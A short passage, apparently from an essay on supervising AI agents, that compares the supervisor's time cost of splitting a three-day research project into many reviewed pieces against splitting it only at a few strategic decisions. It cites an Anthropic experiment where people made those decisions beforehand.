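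The more pieces she divides the work into, the more time she spends supervising it. If she splits the three-day flattery project into 30 pieces and spends ten minutes on each, she spends five hours instead of the half hour that three daily checks would take. Pieces that finish at night wait until morning for her review. She would spend most of the five hours approving restarted jobs and routine comparisons, which an agent can handle without much freedom.

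She could instead divide the project only at the three or so decisions that need strategic judgement. This takes her minutes and she still makes the most important choices, but the agent has to recognise such a decision and stop. In the Anthropic experiment, people avoided this problem by making those decisions before the agents started. They could do so because they already knew what a solution would look like.
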